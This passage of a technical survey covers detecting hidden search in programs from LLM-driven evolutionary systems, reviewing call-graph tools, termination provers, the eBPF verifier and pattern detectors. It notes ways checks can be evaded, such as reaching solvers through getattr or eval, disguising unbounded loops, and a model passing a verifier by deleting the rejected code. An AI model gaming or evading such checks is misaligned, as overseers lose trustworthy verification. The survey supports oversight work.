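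The evolved program in *EvoAlloc* (2026) relies even more on its own code. It tries five starting layouts for the same 26 circles. Each layout goes through up to 35,000 annealing iterations, ten rounds of radius expansion and 14 gradient steps, all in functions with custom names. A linear program (an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) then sets the radii, and the main loop keeps the layout with the largest sum of radii. If the linear-programming step uses a library solver, an import check would flag only that step and miss the annealing, which can run for up to 175,000 iterations across the five layouts.

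In *SeaEvo* (2026), the best program for packing 21 circles into a rectangle calls SLSQP from several random starting points. An import check would find the call but not the loop that restarts it, so in programs like these the check is better at detecting search than at measuring how much there is.

### How accurate Python call graphs are

PyCG builds a call graph in two stages. It first records which functions, classes and modules each name could refer to, including functions that the program passes as arguments or returns from other functions, and repeats this until it finds no new links. It then connects the caller in each call to every function that the called name could refer to. PyCG ignores conditions and assumes that either branch of an `if` could run. This suits a search for optimizers because the graph includes calls in rarely used branches.

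Salis and colleagues tested PyCG on five real Python packages of up to about 3,200 lines. One of the researchers had worked out each package's call graph by hand, and PyCG found between 61.6% and 89.7% of the calls, depending on the package. Two older tools, Pyan and Depends, found only 20.6% and 14.4% on average.

In *JARVIS* (2023), Huang, Yan and colleagues built a successor that also accounts for the order of statements, so it can tell when a variable has been reassigned before a call. They compared it with PyCG on six applications. To establish the true call graphs, they logged calls while the applications' tests ran, then read the code to find calls the tests had missed. This took six person-months. *NoCFG* (2021) compares another tool's call graphs with those recorded while the tests of five projects ran.

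| Tool | Test | Precision | Recall | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCG | Five packages | 99.2% | 69.9% | Salis and colleagues |
| PyCG | Six applications, own code only | 99% | 76% | Huang and colleagues |
| JARVIS | Six applications, own code only | 99% | 82% | Huang and colleagues |
| PyCG | Six applications, with calls inside libraries | 19% | 48% | Huang and colleagues |
| JARVIS | Six applications, with calls inside libraries | 35% | 60% | Huang and colleagues |
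| NoCFG | Five projects, against recorded calls | 89.7% | 89.0% | *NoCFG* |

The results for calls inside libraries are much worse, partly because Huang and colleagues scored whole chains of calls there, and one wrong link makes every later link wrong too. The libraries' size is also a problem. PyCG's full analysis crashed or exceeded 24 hours on all six applications, so its figures in that row come from a single pass.

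A check for optimizers can avoid most of this by not analyzing library code. When PyCG reaches a function whose source it doesn't have, it records the call without analyzing the function. That is enough to find a call to `scipy.optimize.minimize`, so the results for an application's own code are more relevant.

NoCFG's higher recall isn't directly comparable, because the recorded graphs contain only calls that the tests executed. Missing a call that no test reached therefore doesn't lower its recall. Its precision is a lower bound, since a correct link counts as an error if no test used it.

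A newer tool, *CPyGraph* (2026), analyzes bytecode, the lower-level instructions that the Python interpreter runs. It has 100% recall and 91.4% precision on its own benchmark, which covers control flow and data dependence as well as calls. On the 112 tiny programs that Salis and colleagues wrote to test individual Python features, it only ties with PyCG. Both produce no false links on 111 programs and miss no links on 103. Its perfect recall on its own benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its recall on real programs.

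None of these tests involved generated programs or optimizers. The circle-packing programs are single files with mostly direct calls, so recall may well be higher on code of that kind. Longer paths are easier to miss because one missing link breaks them. If a tool finds each link 70% of the time and its errors are independent, it finds all of a three-link path about 34% of the time. A cautious check should therefore also report any listed import for which it finds no path.

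The closest measured task comes from software security. Both teams used their tools to find projects that call library functions with known vulnerabilities, which is the same check with a list of vulnerable functions instead of optimizers. Salis and colleagues found that 42 of 106 projects called the vulnerable `load` function in PyYAML, a library for reading data files. Huang and colleagues used JARVIS to find six call chains that end in vulnerable functions, one in each of six projects, and confirmed all six by hand. They didn't report how many chains JARVIS missed, so their result is good evidence of its precision but not its recall.

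### Calls chosen at run time

Much of the lost recall comes from calls whose target depends on a value that exists only when the program runs. For example, `getattr(scipy.optimize, name)` looks up a function from the text in `name`. That text could come from a file, a random choice or a calculation, and a static tool can't always work it out. PyCG doesn't model `getattr`, or `eval`, which runs text as code. *NoCFG* attributes its recall of less than 100% to missing support for this kind of lookup.

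JARVIS also misses functions that a program keeps in lists, tuples and dictionaries. This can happen even when nobody is trying to hide an optimizer. For example, a program that tries several SciPy methods in turn might keep them in a list called `SOLVERS` and call `SOLVERS[k](energy, start)`. A check could report such calls as unresolved so that an analyst knows which parts of the program it couldn't assess.

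Logging the library functions that a program enters as it runs avoids the problem, because `getattr` has already returned a particular function by the time the call happens. Python's built-in `trace` module can list these functions, and Huang and colleagues used it to collect their call logs. They had to filter out calls that the interpreter makes when it imports a module. Solvers in compiled code may be missing from the list unless the program reaches them through a Python function.

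Another option is to replace each listed function with a wrapper that logs the call and then runs the original. The wrappers must be installed before the generated program loads. Otherwise, `from scipy.optimize import minimize` gives the program the original function, and the log stays empty.

A wrapper can also count how often the solver evaluates the objective-like function, as a rough measure of how much searching happens inside the library. This count can overstate the search, because when a program doesn't supply a gradient, SLSQP estimates it by changing one variable at a time. For the OpenEvolve program, each estimate takes 78 extra evaluations, few of which test serious candidates.

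Like any dynamic analysis, a log covers only the inputs that someone tried. PyCG would report a call even in a branch that no run reached, so it makes sense to use both.

### Flags that may not matter

Many routines optimize internally, though their users don't think of them as optimizers. SciPy's `curve_fit` adjusts a curve's parameters to reduce its distance from the data, and the `fit` methods of many SciPy probability distributions search numerically for the parameters that make the data most likely. Logistic regression in scikit-learn usually calls a numerical minimizer too.

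Some library functions, such as `curve_fit`, run an optimizer internally. A static check that doesn't examine library code reports `curve_fit` only if it is on the list of known optimizers, whereas a log of every function entered will show the optimizer inside it. That flag is accurate, since an optimizer did run, but the candidates were curve parameters, not answers to the program's main problem. If the program used the curve only to print a summary, the optimization had no effect on its answer.

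*ExpEvolve* (2026) includes a harder case. In one version of circle packing, the evolved program chooses only the centers, and a linear program then finds the radii with the largest sum. Two radii can't add up to more than the distance between their centers, and no radius can exceed the distance from its center to the nearest side. The starting code solves this linear program with HiGHS, a solver that comes with SciPy. A forbidden list would therefore flag the starting code and every descendant that kept the solver, even one that placed its centers by a fixed formula.

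Comparing each program with the starting code would remove these flags, because only new calls would count. For the flags that remain, an analyst can check which variables the solver adjusts and whether its result reaches the returned answer. A solver that moves the centers is searching over layouts, while one that sets the radii for fixed centers affects the score without searching over layouts.

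Missed searches are a more serious weakness. Among the eight test programs, the check flags only the library minimizer. It misses the other two clear searches, the random search and the hill climber, because they call no listed function. Its precision is therefore 1 and its recall is 1/3.

### Forbidden and permitted lists

The check so far uses a list of forbidden optimizers, so anything not on the list passes. Its flags are easy to interpret because each one points to a known optimizer. But the list needs constant upkeep, because a new solver library passes until someone adds it. A copy of a solver's source code also passes if it is pasted into the program under another name.

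A permitted list instead names the functions that a program may call, and a program that calls any other function fails. OpenEvolve's starting program shows how short such a list could be. Apart from a function it defines itself, the evolved part calls seven NumPy functions (`zeros`, `ones`, `cos`, `sin`, `sqrt`, `sum` and `clip`) and Python's `range` and `min`. With only these on the list, the final program fails because it imports SciPy. The *EvoAlloc* program fails too, because it calls NumPy's random-number generator.

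The same list would reject `np.array`, which has nothing to do with search. A program that fails a check against a permitted list has therefore broken a rule, but it doesn't necessarily contain an inner search. The list also has to name individual functions, since permitting all of SciPy would permit its optimizers. The tool has to reject calls it can't resolve, along with `eval`, `getattr` and anything that starts another program, because generated code could use them to reach a solver without naming it.

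A forbidden list is better for studying what a run has produced, because it raises fewer false alarms and identifies the optimizer. A permitted list is safer for users who accept only search-free code, because it rejects unfamiliar libraries by default. Neither list is enough to ensure that code is search-free. A hill climber that shifts each circle slightly left, right, up and down, and keeps any improvement, passes both because it needs only arithmetic and comparisons.

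The evaluator can enforce a forbidden list more firmly by running programs in a sandbox without the forbidden libraries, where an import through `getattr` or `eval` fails like any other. For a task like the one in *ExpEvolve*, the linear program would have to run outside the sandbox. If optimization still raises the score under such a ban, the outer loop will tend to replace programs that called SciPy with programs that contain their own search code, which a check based on names can't find.

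## Finding loops without a fixed limit

An analyst can't find a search by its library name if the program implements it in its own code. But such a search usually needs a loop, so the analyst can check how many times each loop can run. The block-stacking program runs its loops n times because it has n blocks to place. A search often has no fixed limit, because nobody knows in advance how many candidates it must try, so it runs until an answer is good enough or time runs out. In Python that usually means a `while` loop, so the crudest check flags every `while` in the syntax tree.

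### Proving that a loop ends

Some loop limits are easy to see in the code. A loop over `range(10_000)` runs at most 10,000 times, and `for item in items` runs once per item as long as its body doesn't add to the list.

For `while` loops, analyzers look for a ranking function, a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. The usual choice is a whole number that never goes below zero. This invented program recolors a graph so that fewer edges join two vertices of the same color:

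```python
def recolor(graph, colors):
    clashes = count_clashes(graph, colors)
    while clashes > 0:
        trial = best_single_change(graph, colors)
        trial_clashes = count_clashes(graph, trial)
        if trial_clashes >= clashes:
            break
        colors, clashes = trial, trial_clashes
    return colors
```

The function `best_single_change` tries every way to recolor one vertex and returns the best result. The proof that the loop ends uses `clashes` as the ranking function:

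1. `clashes` counts edges, so it is a whole number and never negative.
2. The program starts another pass only if `trial_clashes` was smaller than `clashes`. Each such pass therefore lowers `clashes` by at least 1.
3. If the first coloring has 50 clashes, the loop makes at most 50 passes.

`recolor` is an inner search whose score is also its ranking function. Any search that accepts only improvements in a whole-number score has a limit for the same reason, so proving that a loop ends is not evidence against search.

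The argument is weaker for scores with decimals. Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on can continue forever without adding up to more than 1. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so the loop would still stop eventually, but the limit on the number of iterations would be far too large to be useful.

Simulated annealing accepts some worse results, so its score can't serve as a ranking function, but its temperature often can. If the temperature starts at 1, shrinks by 5% on each pass, and the loop stops once it falls below 0.001, the loop makes 135 passes. The evolved circle-packing program from ShinkaEvolve sometimes raises its temperature again, which would break the proof that the loop ends unless the program limits how often that happens.

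Other loops need more than one quantity:

```python
while x > 0:
    x, y = x + y, y - 1
```

Starting from x = 1 and y = 3, `x` takes the values 4, 6, 7, 7, 6, 4, 1 and −3. `x` rises before it falls, and `y` falls on every pass but has no lower bound. The termination proof therefore has two phases. `y` falls until it is negative, and from then on `x` falls. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) cites work on detecting such multiphase ranking functions, as well as nonlinear ones.

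The method fails on a very simple kind of search:

```python
points = random_points(n)
while smallest_gap(points) < target:
    points = random_points(n)
```

No quantity in this loop decreases on every pass, because a new arrangement can be worse than the last. If the target is impossible, the loop never ends. If random draws have some chance of reaching the target, the loop will end with probability 1, but no number of passes is guaranteed to be enough.

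Automatic analysis fails on the hill climber, one of the eight test programs, for a different reason. A reader can see that the program stops after about ten seconds, but a tool can't establish this unless someone adds the assumption that `time.monotonic()` moves forward. Even then, the number of passes depends on the machine. Programs written for AlphaEvolve's search mode, which has a fixed time budget, may well contain loops of this form.

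### How well termination provers work

Termination provers try to find these arguments automatically. No tool can decide whether a program terminates in every case, so a prover must sometimes stop without an answer. The best recent measurements come from the Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP. Its 2026 termination category had 2,146 C programs, of which 1,346 always end and 800 can run forever. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

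Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, give these results for the three highest-ranked tools:

| Tool | Programs solved | Correct but unconfirmed | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 162 | 1 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 1,558 (73%) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| AProVE | 1,011 (47%) | 42 | 0 | 0 |

An unconfirmed answer is a correct answer whose supporting evidence no independent checker could confirm. A wrong proof is a claim that a program always ends when it doesn't. The competition deducts 32 points for a wrong proof and awards 2 for a correct one, which gives developers good reason to make their tools withhold uncertain answers. The zeros in the last column are the most encouraging part of the table for anyone who wants to accept programs based on a proof.

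Each tool's performance depends heavily on the kind of code. In the detailed results from SV-COMP (2026), PROTON scored 37 of a possible 257 points on termination tasks from Linux device drivers, while UAutomizer scored 201. On programs built around uthash, a hash-table library, PROTON scored 54 of 64 and UAutomizer scored 0.

*KoAT* (2026), a paper on another termination tool, cites a 2025 competition entry in which PROTON used a fine-tuned language model to propose ranking functions. A conventional solver can check whether the proposed quantity decreases on every pass and has a lower bound, so a wrong guess need not lead to a wrong result.

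These success rates probably overstate what a prover could do with generated programs. The competition tests termination only on C, while most of the evolved programs described so far are in Python and rely on decimal arithmetic and large libraries. The rates also measure whether a tool can determine that a program ends, not whether the program searches.

### Searches with limits and other loops without them

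Many searches have a fixed limit. This line tries every setting of 30 yes-or-no choices and keeps the cheapest:

```python
best = min(itertools.product([0, 1], repeat=30), key=cost)
```

The program makes exactly 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) trials, one for each setting, which takes about 18 minutes at a million trials per second. A prover could easily establish this limit, and a check for open-ended loops would pass the program.

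Sometimes a search has no visible loop. The expression `grid[np.argmin(energy(grid))]` scores every point in a grid and returns the best one. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid holds a million candidates, but the loop over them is inside NumPy's compiled code. Recursion can also replace a loop. For example, a function might move one point slightly, compare scores, and call itself with the better arrangement. In the call graph, this appears as an arrow from the function back to itself, or as a longer cycle if two functions call each other, so the check should look for call-graph cycles as well as `while` statements.

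Many open-ended loops have nothing to do with search. A server repeatedly waits for a request and answers it, with no limit by design. A parser reads text until it reaches the end. A termination prover improves on the crude check for the parser, because the number of unread characters is a ranking function as long as each pass reads at least one. With that proof, the check would no longer flag the parser, but it would still flag the server.

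Newton's method, already a borderline case, also loops until a condition holds, but some algebra gives a limit on the number of updates. If the estimate `x` is above the true root r, the next error is (x − r)²/(2x), which is less than half the current one. For a = 2, the first error is about 0.586, and the loop stops once the error is below roughly 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so 30 updates are enough in exact arithmetic. The program needs only four, so a proven limit can be a poor estimate of how much work a loop does.

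Of the eight test programs, the crude check flags Newton's method and the hill climber. The hill climber is one of three clear searches, so recall is 1/3. Precision is 0.5 if Newton's method doesn't count as a search. Adding the check for library calls catches the library minimizer and raises recall to 2/3. The random search still goes undetected because its loop has a fixed limit.

The lack of a fixed limit is also easy to hide. Replacing `while True` with `for _ in range(10**9)` gives the loop a limit without changing anything a user would notice. The loop's stopping condition can be more informative than the lack of a limit. A loop that checks the time while repeatedly changing an answer is probably a search, because a fixed rule seldom depends on how much time is left.

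### Accepting only programs with a proven limit

A user could reject any program whose work has no proven limit. Linux does this for eBPF, a system that lets applications run their own code inside the operating system's kernel. An endless loop there could freeze the machine, so a verifier examines each program before the kernel loads it.

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* says that the verifier starts at the first instruction, follows every possible path and simulates each instruction on the way. It doesn't look for a ranking function. The verifier once rejected all loops. According to eBPF Docs, it has accepted bounded loops since Linux 5.3, but it must simulate each iteration in turn. A loop that runs 100 times, with 20 instructions and a few branches in its body, therefore uses up a few thousand instructions of the verifier's instruction limit.

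That allowance is 1 million explored instructions, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *bpf design QA*. Kernel developer Alexei Starovoitov told an audience in 2025 that the figure was "just a number that felt big in 2019". Programs now often reach it, according to the Linux news site LWN (2025).

The limit leaves room for a fair amount of searching. Suppose that producing, scoring and comparing one candidate takes 30 instructions. Then

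1,000,000 / 30 ≈ 33,333

candidates fit. That is more than three times as many as the random search tries. It is also just enough for every setting of 15 yes-or-no choices, which needs 32,768 × 30 = 983,040 instructions. All 30 choices would need about 32 billion.

Real candidates usually take more instructions. An arrangement of ten points has 45 pairs, and at ten instructions per pair, computing the score alone takes 450, so only about 2,200 arrangements fit within the limit. Branches reduce that number further, because when the verifier can't determine whether `score > best_score` will hold, it has to follow both outcomes unless it can show that one leads to a state it has already covered. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (qmonnet, 2023) explains that programs with more branches have a smaller effective limit.

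A lower limit would exclude more searches, but also useful fixed rules. If the block-stacking program takes ten instructions per pass, its two loops use 20,000 instructions for 1,000 blocks. A limit that allows this also allows a search to check about 670 candidates at 30 instructions each. Proving that a program stays within a limit is therefore a poor way to guarantee that it contains no search, though it is a good way to guarantee a response time.

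The verifier's instruction limit also doesn't cap the work a program does when it runs. *BPF verifier complexity limit*, a small demonstration by viveksb007, compiles the same nested loops in two ways. When the inner loop is copied into the outer one, the verifier rejects the program after processing 1,000,001 instructions. When the inner loop has its own function, the verifier accepts the program after processing 6,742, presumably because it doesn't repeat the inner analysis on every outer pass. The accepted program can still run all the loop passes of the rejected one.

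A program could also spread a search over many runs. The kernel can call an eBPF program each time a packet arrives, for example, and the program can keep data between calls. It could try one candidate per packet and store the best so far, with no loop in its code.

The verifier also rejects harmless programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers made so that it would accept eBPF programs. In 27 of them, the developers split or simplified a program that had exceeded one of the verifier's internal limits. The developers of BMC, a caching program, had to divide their code into seven parts.

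### Language models writing for the verifier

Language models can often meet these requirements. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, used a language model to generate 100 programs for congestion control, which decides how much data a computer sends before it waits for a reply. The prompt ruled out unbounded loops, floating-point arithmetic and locking. The verifier accepted 63 programs at the first attempt and another 19 after the model received the error messages. The remaining 18 aren't necessarily searches, since the verifier also rejects code for faults such as unsafe memory access.

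Results were worse for a different task in *Polymorph* (Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenEvolve to generate policies that decide which file data Linux keeps in memory. Many attempts failed to compile or ended in an error, even with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model. A second evolutionary system, SkyDiscover, never produced code that passed the verifier. The OpenEvolve policies that did run were badly overfitted, with hard-coded parameters that seemed to suit one recording of file accesses.

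An acceptance rate can also be misleadingly high, because a model can satisfy the verifier by deleting the code that caused the rejection. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) guards against this in a benchmark of 75 repair tasks. A repair counts only if the kernel loads the program and the program then passes tests of its intended behavior.

Sysman and colleagues' own system also gets around a limit, though they weren't trying to evade one. An AI agent writes a kernel policy once and leaves some of its parameters adjustable. A separate program outside the kernel then searches for better values while the computer is running. On 11 recorded workloads, this raised throughput by an average of 8.4% over Linux's usual policy, compared with 4.2% for the best existing alternative. The kernel policy has to pass the verifier, but the verifier never checks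 the search program. A rule that accepts only code with a proven limit therefore has to cover every program that can change the answer.

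## Finding objective functions and the pattern of trying, scoring and keeping

Both earlier checks miss the random search among the eight test programs, because it calls no known optimizer and its loop has a fixed limit. An analyst can find it by tracing where each score comes from and what depends on it.

### Objective-like functions

`smallest_gap` is objective-like in `place_points` because its result is used in a comparison that determines which candidate is kept. The same function is only a measurement in a program that calls it once to print a summary of a finished arrangement. An analyst therefore can't identify objective-like functions from their names or contents alone.

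A program can compute a candidate's score without a separate function. For example, a hill climber could work out the smallest distance inside its loop and use the result directly in an `if` test. A detector should therefore look for any number that the program computes from a candidate and then compares.

### A detector in four steps

The detector below is an illustration, not a published tool. It is easiest to follow on the main loop of the hill climber:

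```python
while time.monotonic() < stop:
    trial = nudge_one(points)
    trial_score = smallest_gap(trial)
    if trial_score > score:
        points, score = trial, trial_score
return points
```

1. Find calls that the loop repeats with arguments that can change. `nudge_one(points)` and `smallest_gap(trial)` qualify. `time.monotonic()` doesn't, because it takes no argument.
2. Follow each returned value to a comparison. The result of `smallest_gap` goes straight into `trial_score > score`. The result of `nudge_one` gets there only by way of `smallest_gap`. So `smallest_gap` is the objective-like function, and `nudge_one` produces the candidates.
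3. Find an update that happens only if the comparison succeeds. Here `score` takes the new score and `points` takes `trial`, the candidate that the program has just scored. Both are best-so-far variables.
4. Check that a best-so-far variable reaches the output. The last line returns `points`.

The third step excludes the most code. Many loops compute a number, compare it with something and then, for example, print a warning or increment a counter, but only a search stores the candidate it has just scored. The fourth step removes searches that have no effect on the program's answer, such as one left over from an earlier version of an evolved program.

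An analyst can also use the same data flow to tell, without running the program, whether scores affect later candidates. In the hill climber, `points` goes back into `nudge_one` on the next pass, so a better score changes what the program tries next. In `place_points`, `random_points(n)` never uses `best`, so the scores affect only the final answer.

Ordinary variations in coding style make the steps harder to automate. Simulated annealing often accepts a candidate with a test like this one:

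```python
if random.random() < math.exp((trial_score - score) / temperature):
```

The score passes through a subtraction, a division and an exponential before the program compares it. A tool that searches for `trial_score > score` would miss the comparison, but one that follows values through arithmetic would find it. Another program might save every result in a list and call `max` on the list after the loop. The comparison then happens inside a built-in function, so the detector has to recognize that `max`, `min` and `sorted` compare values. A third program might put the comparison in a helper such as `is_better(trial, points)`. Following the score into the helper requires a call graph, and even good Python call graphs miss some calls.

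On the eight test programs, the four steps flag the random search and the hill climber. They don't flag Newton's method, because its loop measures the error of one estimate and then stores a different, unmeasured one. If the detector treats `max` with a `key` function as a combined loop, comparison and update, it also flags greedy packing, where `priority` scores the bins. Together with the check for library calls, it finds all three clear searches, and its only doubtful flag is greedy packing. But the same eight programs shaped the steps, so this result is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on other code.

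### How compilers recognize a running maximum

Compilers already look for a simple version of this pattern so that they can run parts of a loop in parallel. If a loop only finds the largest number in a list, the compiler can make the program split the list, find the largest number in each part at the same time, and compare the results. A loop that produces one value from many is called a reduction. *Improving Vectorization of Select Reduction* (Chen and Panchenko, 2023) distinguishes reductions that combine values, such as a sum, from those that select one of them, such as a maximum.

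A plain maximum keeps the best score but not the candidate it belongs to. Chen and Panchenko's goal was to recognize loops that keep both. In Python, such a loop might look like this:

```python
for i in range(n):
    if a[i] > top:
        top, where = a[i], i
```

The compiler recognizes the pattern in two stages. It first labels the variables separately, `top` as a running maximum and `where` as the last position at which some test succeeded. It then detects that one comparison controls both and relabels `where` as the position of the maximum. It must also determine how ties are handled, since `>` keeps the first of two equal values and `>=` keeps the last.

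The compiler framework LLVM has since gained this ability. In a 2025 code review titled *Vectorize selecting last IV of min/max element*, Hahn proposed a test for loops that select the position of a minimum or maximum. A further change, *Support argmin/argmax with strict predicates*, added support for comparisons such as `>`, which select the first of several equal values.

Ginsbach and O'Boyle (2017), in *Discovery and Exploitation of General Reductions*, built a detector for a wider range of reductions. A match requires a loop whose number of passes is known before it starts and a variable that the loop updates on every pass. The variable's new value may depend only on its old value, on numbers read from arrays in a regular order, and on quantities that stay constant during the loop. The researchers write these conditions as constraints, and a solver searches for sets of instructions that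 satisfy them all. The solver fills in one part of the pattern at a time and backtracks when a partial match breaks a condition.

In 40 C and C++ benchmark programs, Ginsbach and O'Boyle's detector found 84 reductions to a single number and 6 histograms, which count how many values fall into each of several bins. Intel's compiler found 51 reductions and no histograms. It missed many reductions in the program cutcp because the code used the minimum and maximum functions `fmin` and `fmax`, which Ginsbach and O'Boyle's detector recognized as harmless. Their detector generally missed reductions whose loop contained another loop. This would matter for detecting inner search, because scoring one candidate often takes its own loop.

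More seriously, real searches tend to break the conditions for a reduction. The random search creates its candidates during the loop instead of reading them from an array. The hill climber also needs the result of one pass before it can start the next. Ginsbach and O'Boyle illustrate that kind of dependence with a loop that adds to two running totals, `sx` and `sy`, whenever a value `t1` is at most 1. If the test compared `t1` with `sx` instead, the loop would no longer be a reduction, because each step would depend on an intermediate result. A running maximum avoids this problem because the order of the comparisons doesn't affect its result.

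A compiler's reduction detector would therefore probably detect a loop that finds the highest value in a sensor log and miss the hill climber, which is the opposite of what an analyst wants. The method is still useful, because an analyst could give the same kind of solver different constraints, such as the four steps above.

### Code that resembles a search

The highest value in a sensor log is also the most difficult false positive for the four-step detector. This invented function passes every step:

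```python
def hottest(log):
    top, top_temp = None, -300.0
    for reading in log:
        temp = to_celsius(reading)
        if temp > top_temp:
            top, top_temp = reading, temp
    return top
```

It has the same structure as `place_points`, except that each `reading` comes from a log instead of a random generator. The readings are records of what happened, not possible answers to a problem, so most analysts wouldn't want this code flagged.

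Tracing the candidates back to their source can help distinguish a search from a loop that only processes data. If they come from a random draw, a small change to an earlier candidate or a systematic listing of options, the loop is probably a search. If they come from a file or an argument, they are more likely to be data. This rule can miss searches. A program might receive a list of delivery routes as an argument and choose the shortest. Another might generate 10,000 arrangements and then loop over the list, so the trace has to continue past the list to the code that filled it.

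Sorting is easier to exclude. Bubble sort repeatedly compares neighboring items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. It may call a scoring function on each item, and its comparisons determine what the program stores. But it keeps every item in the list, whereas a search discards the lower-scoring candidates. The detector can check whether all the items remain, as long as it also checks what the program does with the sorted list. The expression `sorted(candidates, key=smallest_gap)[-1]` sorts the candidates and then drops all but the best one, so it completes a search.

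Thresholding keeps every item whose score passes a fixed mark, as a spam filter does. The detector rejects it because the mark never changes, so there is no best-so-far score. The same rule wrongly rejects a program that searches by drawing random arrangements until one reaches a target. Such a program does not need a best-so-far score because it stops at the first success.

A second pattern could cover searches of that kind by looking for a loop that ends when a candidate passes a test and then returns the candidate. It would also match some error checks, such as a program that requests a web page up to five times, until a reply arrives without an error. It would not match simpler error checks, such as a line that stops the program if a measurement exceeds a tolerance, because they compare a number but don't keep anything.

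Compiler tools face the same difficulty. *MetaphIR* (2026) describes a tool that finds places where a small optimization would apply. One of its patterns matches two divisions in a row, and the optimization is safe only if the product of the two divisors can't overflow (become too large to store in the available space). In one example function, one divisor is 7 and the other comes from a 16-bit number, so the product always fits. In another, nothing limits the divisors, so the tool rejects the match. The tool checks meaning last because that check needs the most information about each function, and by then faster filters have cut 4.8 million functions to 396. A search detector could work in the same order, starting with a quick structural match and then running slower checks on where the candidates come from and what happens to the rejected ones.

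### Syntax-tree patterns on real Java code

Researchers have measured accuracy on a related task, recognizing named algorithms. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Abstract Syntax Tree Patterns for Algorithm Recognition* (2026, first published in 2024), Neumüller, Straub and colleagues wrote patterns for six algorithms and tested them on Java code from open-source projects. They used only the syntax tree because they expected programmers to find tree patterns easier to write than data-flow conditions.

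The pattern for finding the prime factors of a number shows how the method works. It matches a loop with a `<` or `<=` test that contains a second loop whose test uses a division or a remainder. The pattern names the two variables in that second test, and the inner loop must assign a new value to the first variable using the second. Wildcards let the pattern skip unrelated statements, and alternatives let it match, for example, any of Java's kinds of loop.

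Named variables let a tree pattern express part of the try-score-keep structure. A pattern could require that the variable on the left of an `if` test also appear on the right of an assignment beneath it, as in `if trial_score > score: score = trial_score`. The pattern would miss a program that first copied `trial_score` into `new` and then wrote `score = new`, because it matches variables and doesn't follow values. Neumüller and colleagues list data-flow analysis as a possible improvement.

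They compared their patterns with the 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, a language model for code. They gave the model one example of the algorithm and one unrelated method, then had it answer yes or no for each method in the test.

| Algorithm | Labeled implementations | Precision | Recall | F1 | Code Llama's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci | 212 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
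| Palindrome | 168 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Bubble sort | 167 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Prime factors | 21 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Greatest common divisor | 23 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Binary search | 403 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Average | | | | 0.74 | 0.35 |

The precision figures are lower bounds. People labeled only the benchmark methods that text searches had found, so some real implementations probably have no label, and a correct match on one of those counts as an error.

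The perfect score on Fibonacci numbers is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark's implementations are nearly all the same recursive function. Bubble sort is a better test. Neumüller and colleagues also counted how often their pattern found both implementations in a pair. Even when the two shared less than half their syntax, the bubble sort pattern succeeded 92% of the time, while four tools for finding copied code succeeded at most 3% of the time.

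Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range in which it could be. The pattern for binary search found 92 implementations and missed 311. Neumüller and colleagues had based it on only two reference implementations from the web, and they believe it missed a common variant. The results for pairs of implementations that differed only in layout and comments support this explanation, since the pattern found both members of only 23% of these pairs. Small differences in coding can't explain such a low figure, so the pattern must have missed whole groups of identical code.

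A broader pattern might have found more, but broad patterns can also produce false matches and run slowly. The pattern for the greatest common divisor was too permissive, and only 14 of its 40 matches were correct. The binary search pattern took over ten minutes to run, while the others each finished in under a minute. The tool spent most of that time on a few very long methods, trying a huge number of ways to assign their many variables to the pattern.

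Code Llama, by contrast, found 396 of the 403 binary searches but also flagged 9,226 other methods, so only about 4% of its flags were correct.

### Language models with a filter

Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) later combined the two approaches in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance of Algorithm Recognition*. They added a seventh algorithm, matrix transposition, and used three larger models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Newer models may well do better.

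Each model rated every method from 0 to 4 for how likely it was to implement the algorithm. Without help, the models reached F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.70. Showing them two correct implementations first raised these to between 0.75 and 0.77. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was less successful, slightly lowering F1 for GPT-4o mini and Llama and increasing Llama's time per method from 0.33 to 21.64 seconds. This result in particular may not hold for newer models, which often get more training in such reasoning.

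In the main experiment, a pattern filter that needed little compute first removed methods unlikely to contain the algorithm, and the model rated only the rest. The loosest filter for bubble sort, for example, accepted a method if it contained the word `bubble` or `sort`, or at least three common names such as `temp`, `i` and `list`. A stricter structural filter looked for nested loops with array access.

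| Filter | Fewer model calls | Implementations the filter rejected | F1 with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Loose keywords | 72.39% | 18 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| Strict keywords | 89.80% | 131 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| Main structural features | 97.12% | 99 | Up to 0.73 |
| The 2024 patterns | 97.50% | 239 | 0.78 to 0.79 |

Filters can raise F1 even though they reject some correct cases, because the models' errors are usually false positives and filters keep some of those methods from reaching the model. A better model can't recover the correct cases that a filter rejects. The bottom row isn't directly comparable with the others because its figures exclude matrix transposition, which the 2024 patterns don't cover. Of the 239 implementations those patterns rejected, 218 were binary searches.

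Much of this gain may not carry over to generated programs. Only about 1.4% of the methods in the main experiment contained the target algorithm, so a filter could reject nearly everything and still do well. In a population from AlphaEvolve's search mode, most programs may contain an inner search, in which case a good filter would reject few of them and save little time.

Neumüller and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on names. They replaced the identifiers in the code with random ones and repeated the experiment without examples or filters.

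| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.71 |
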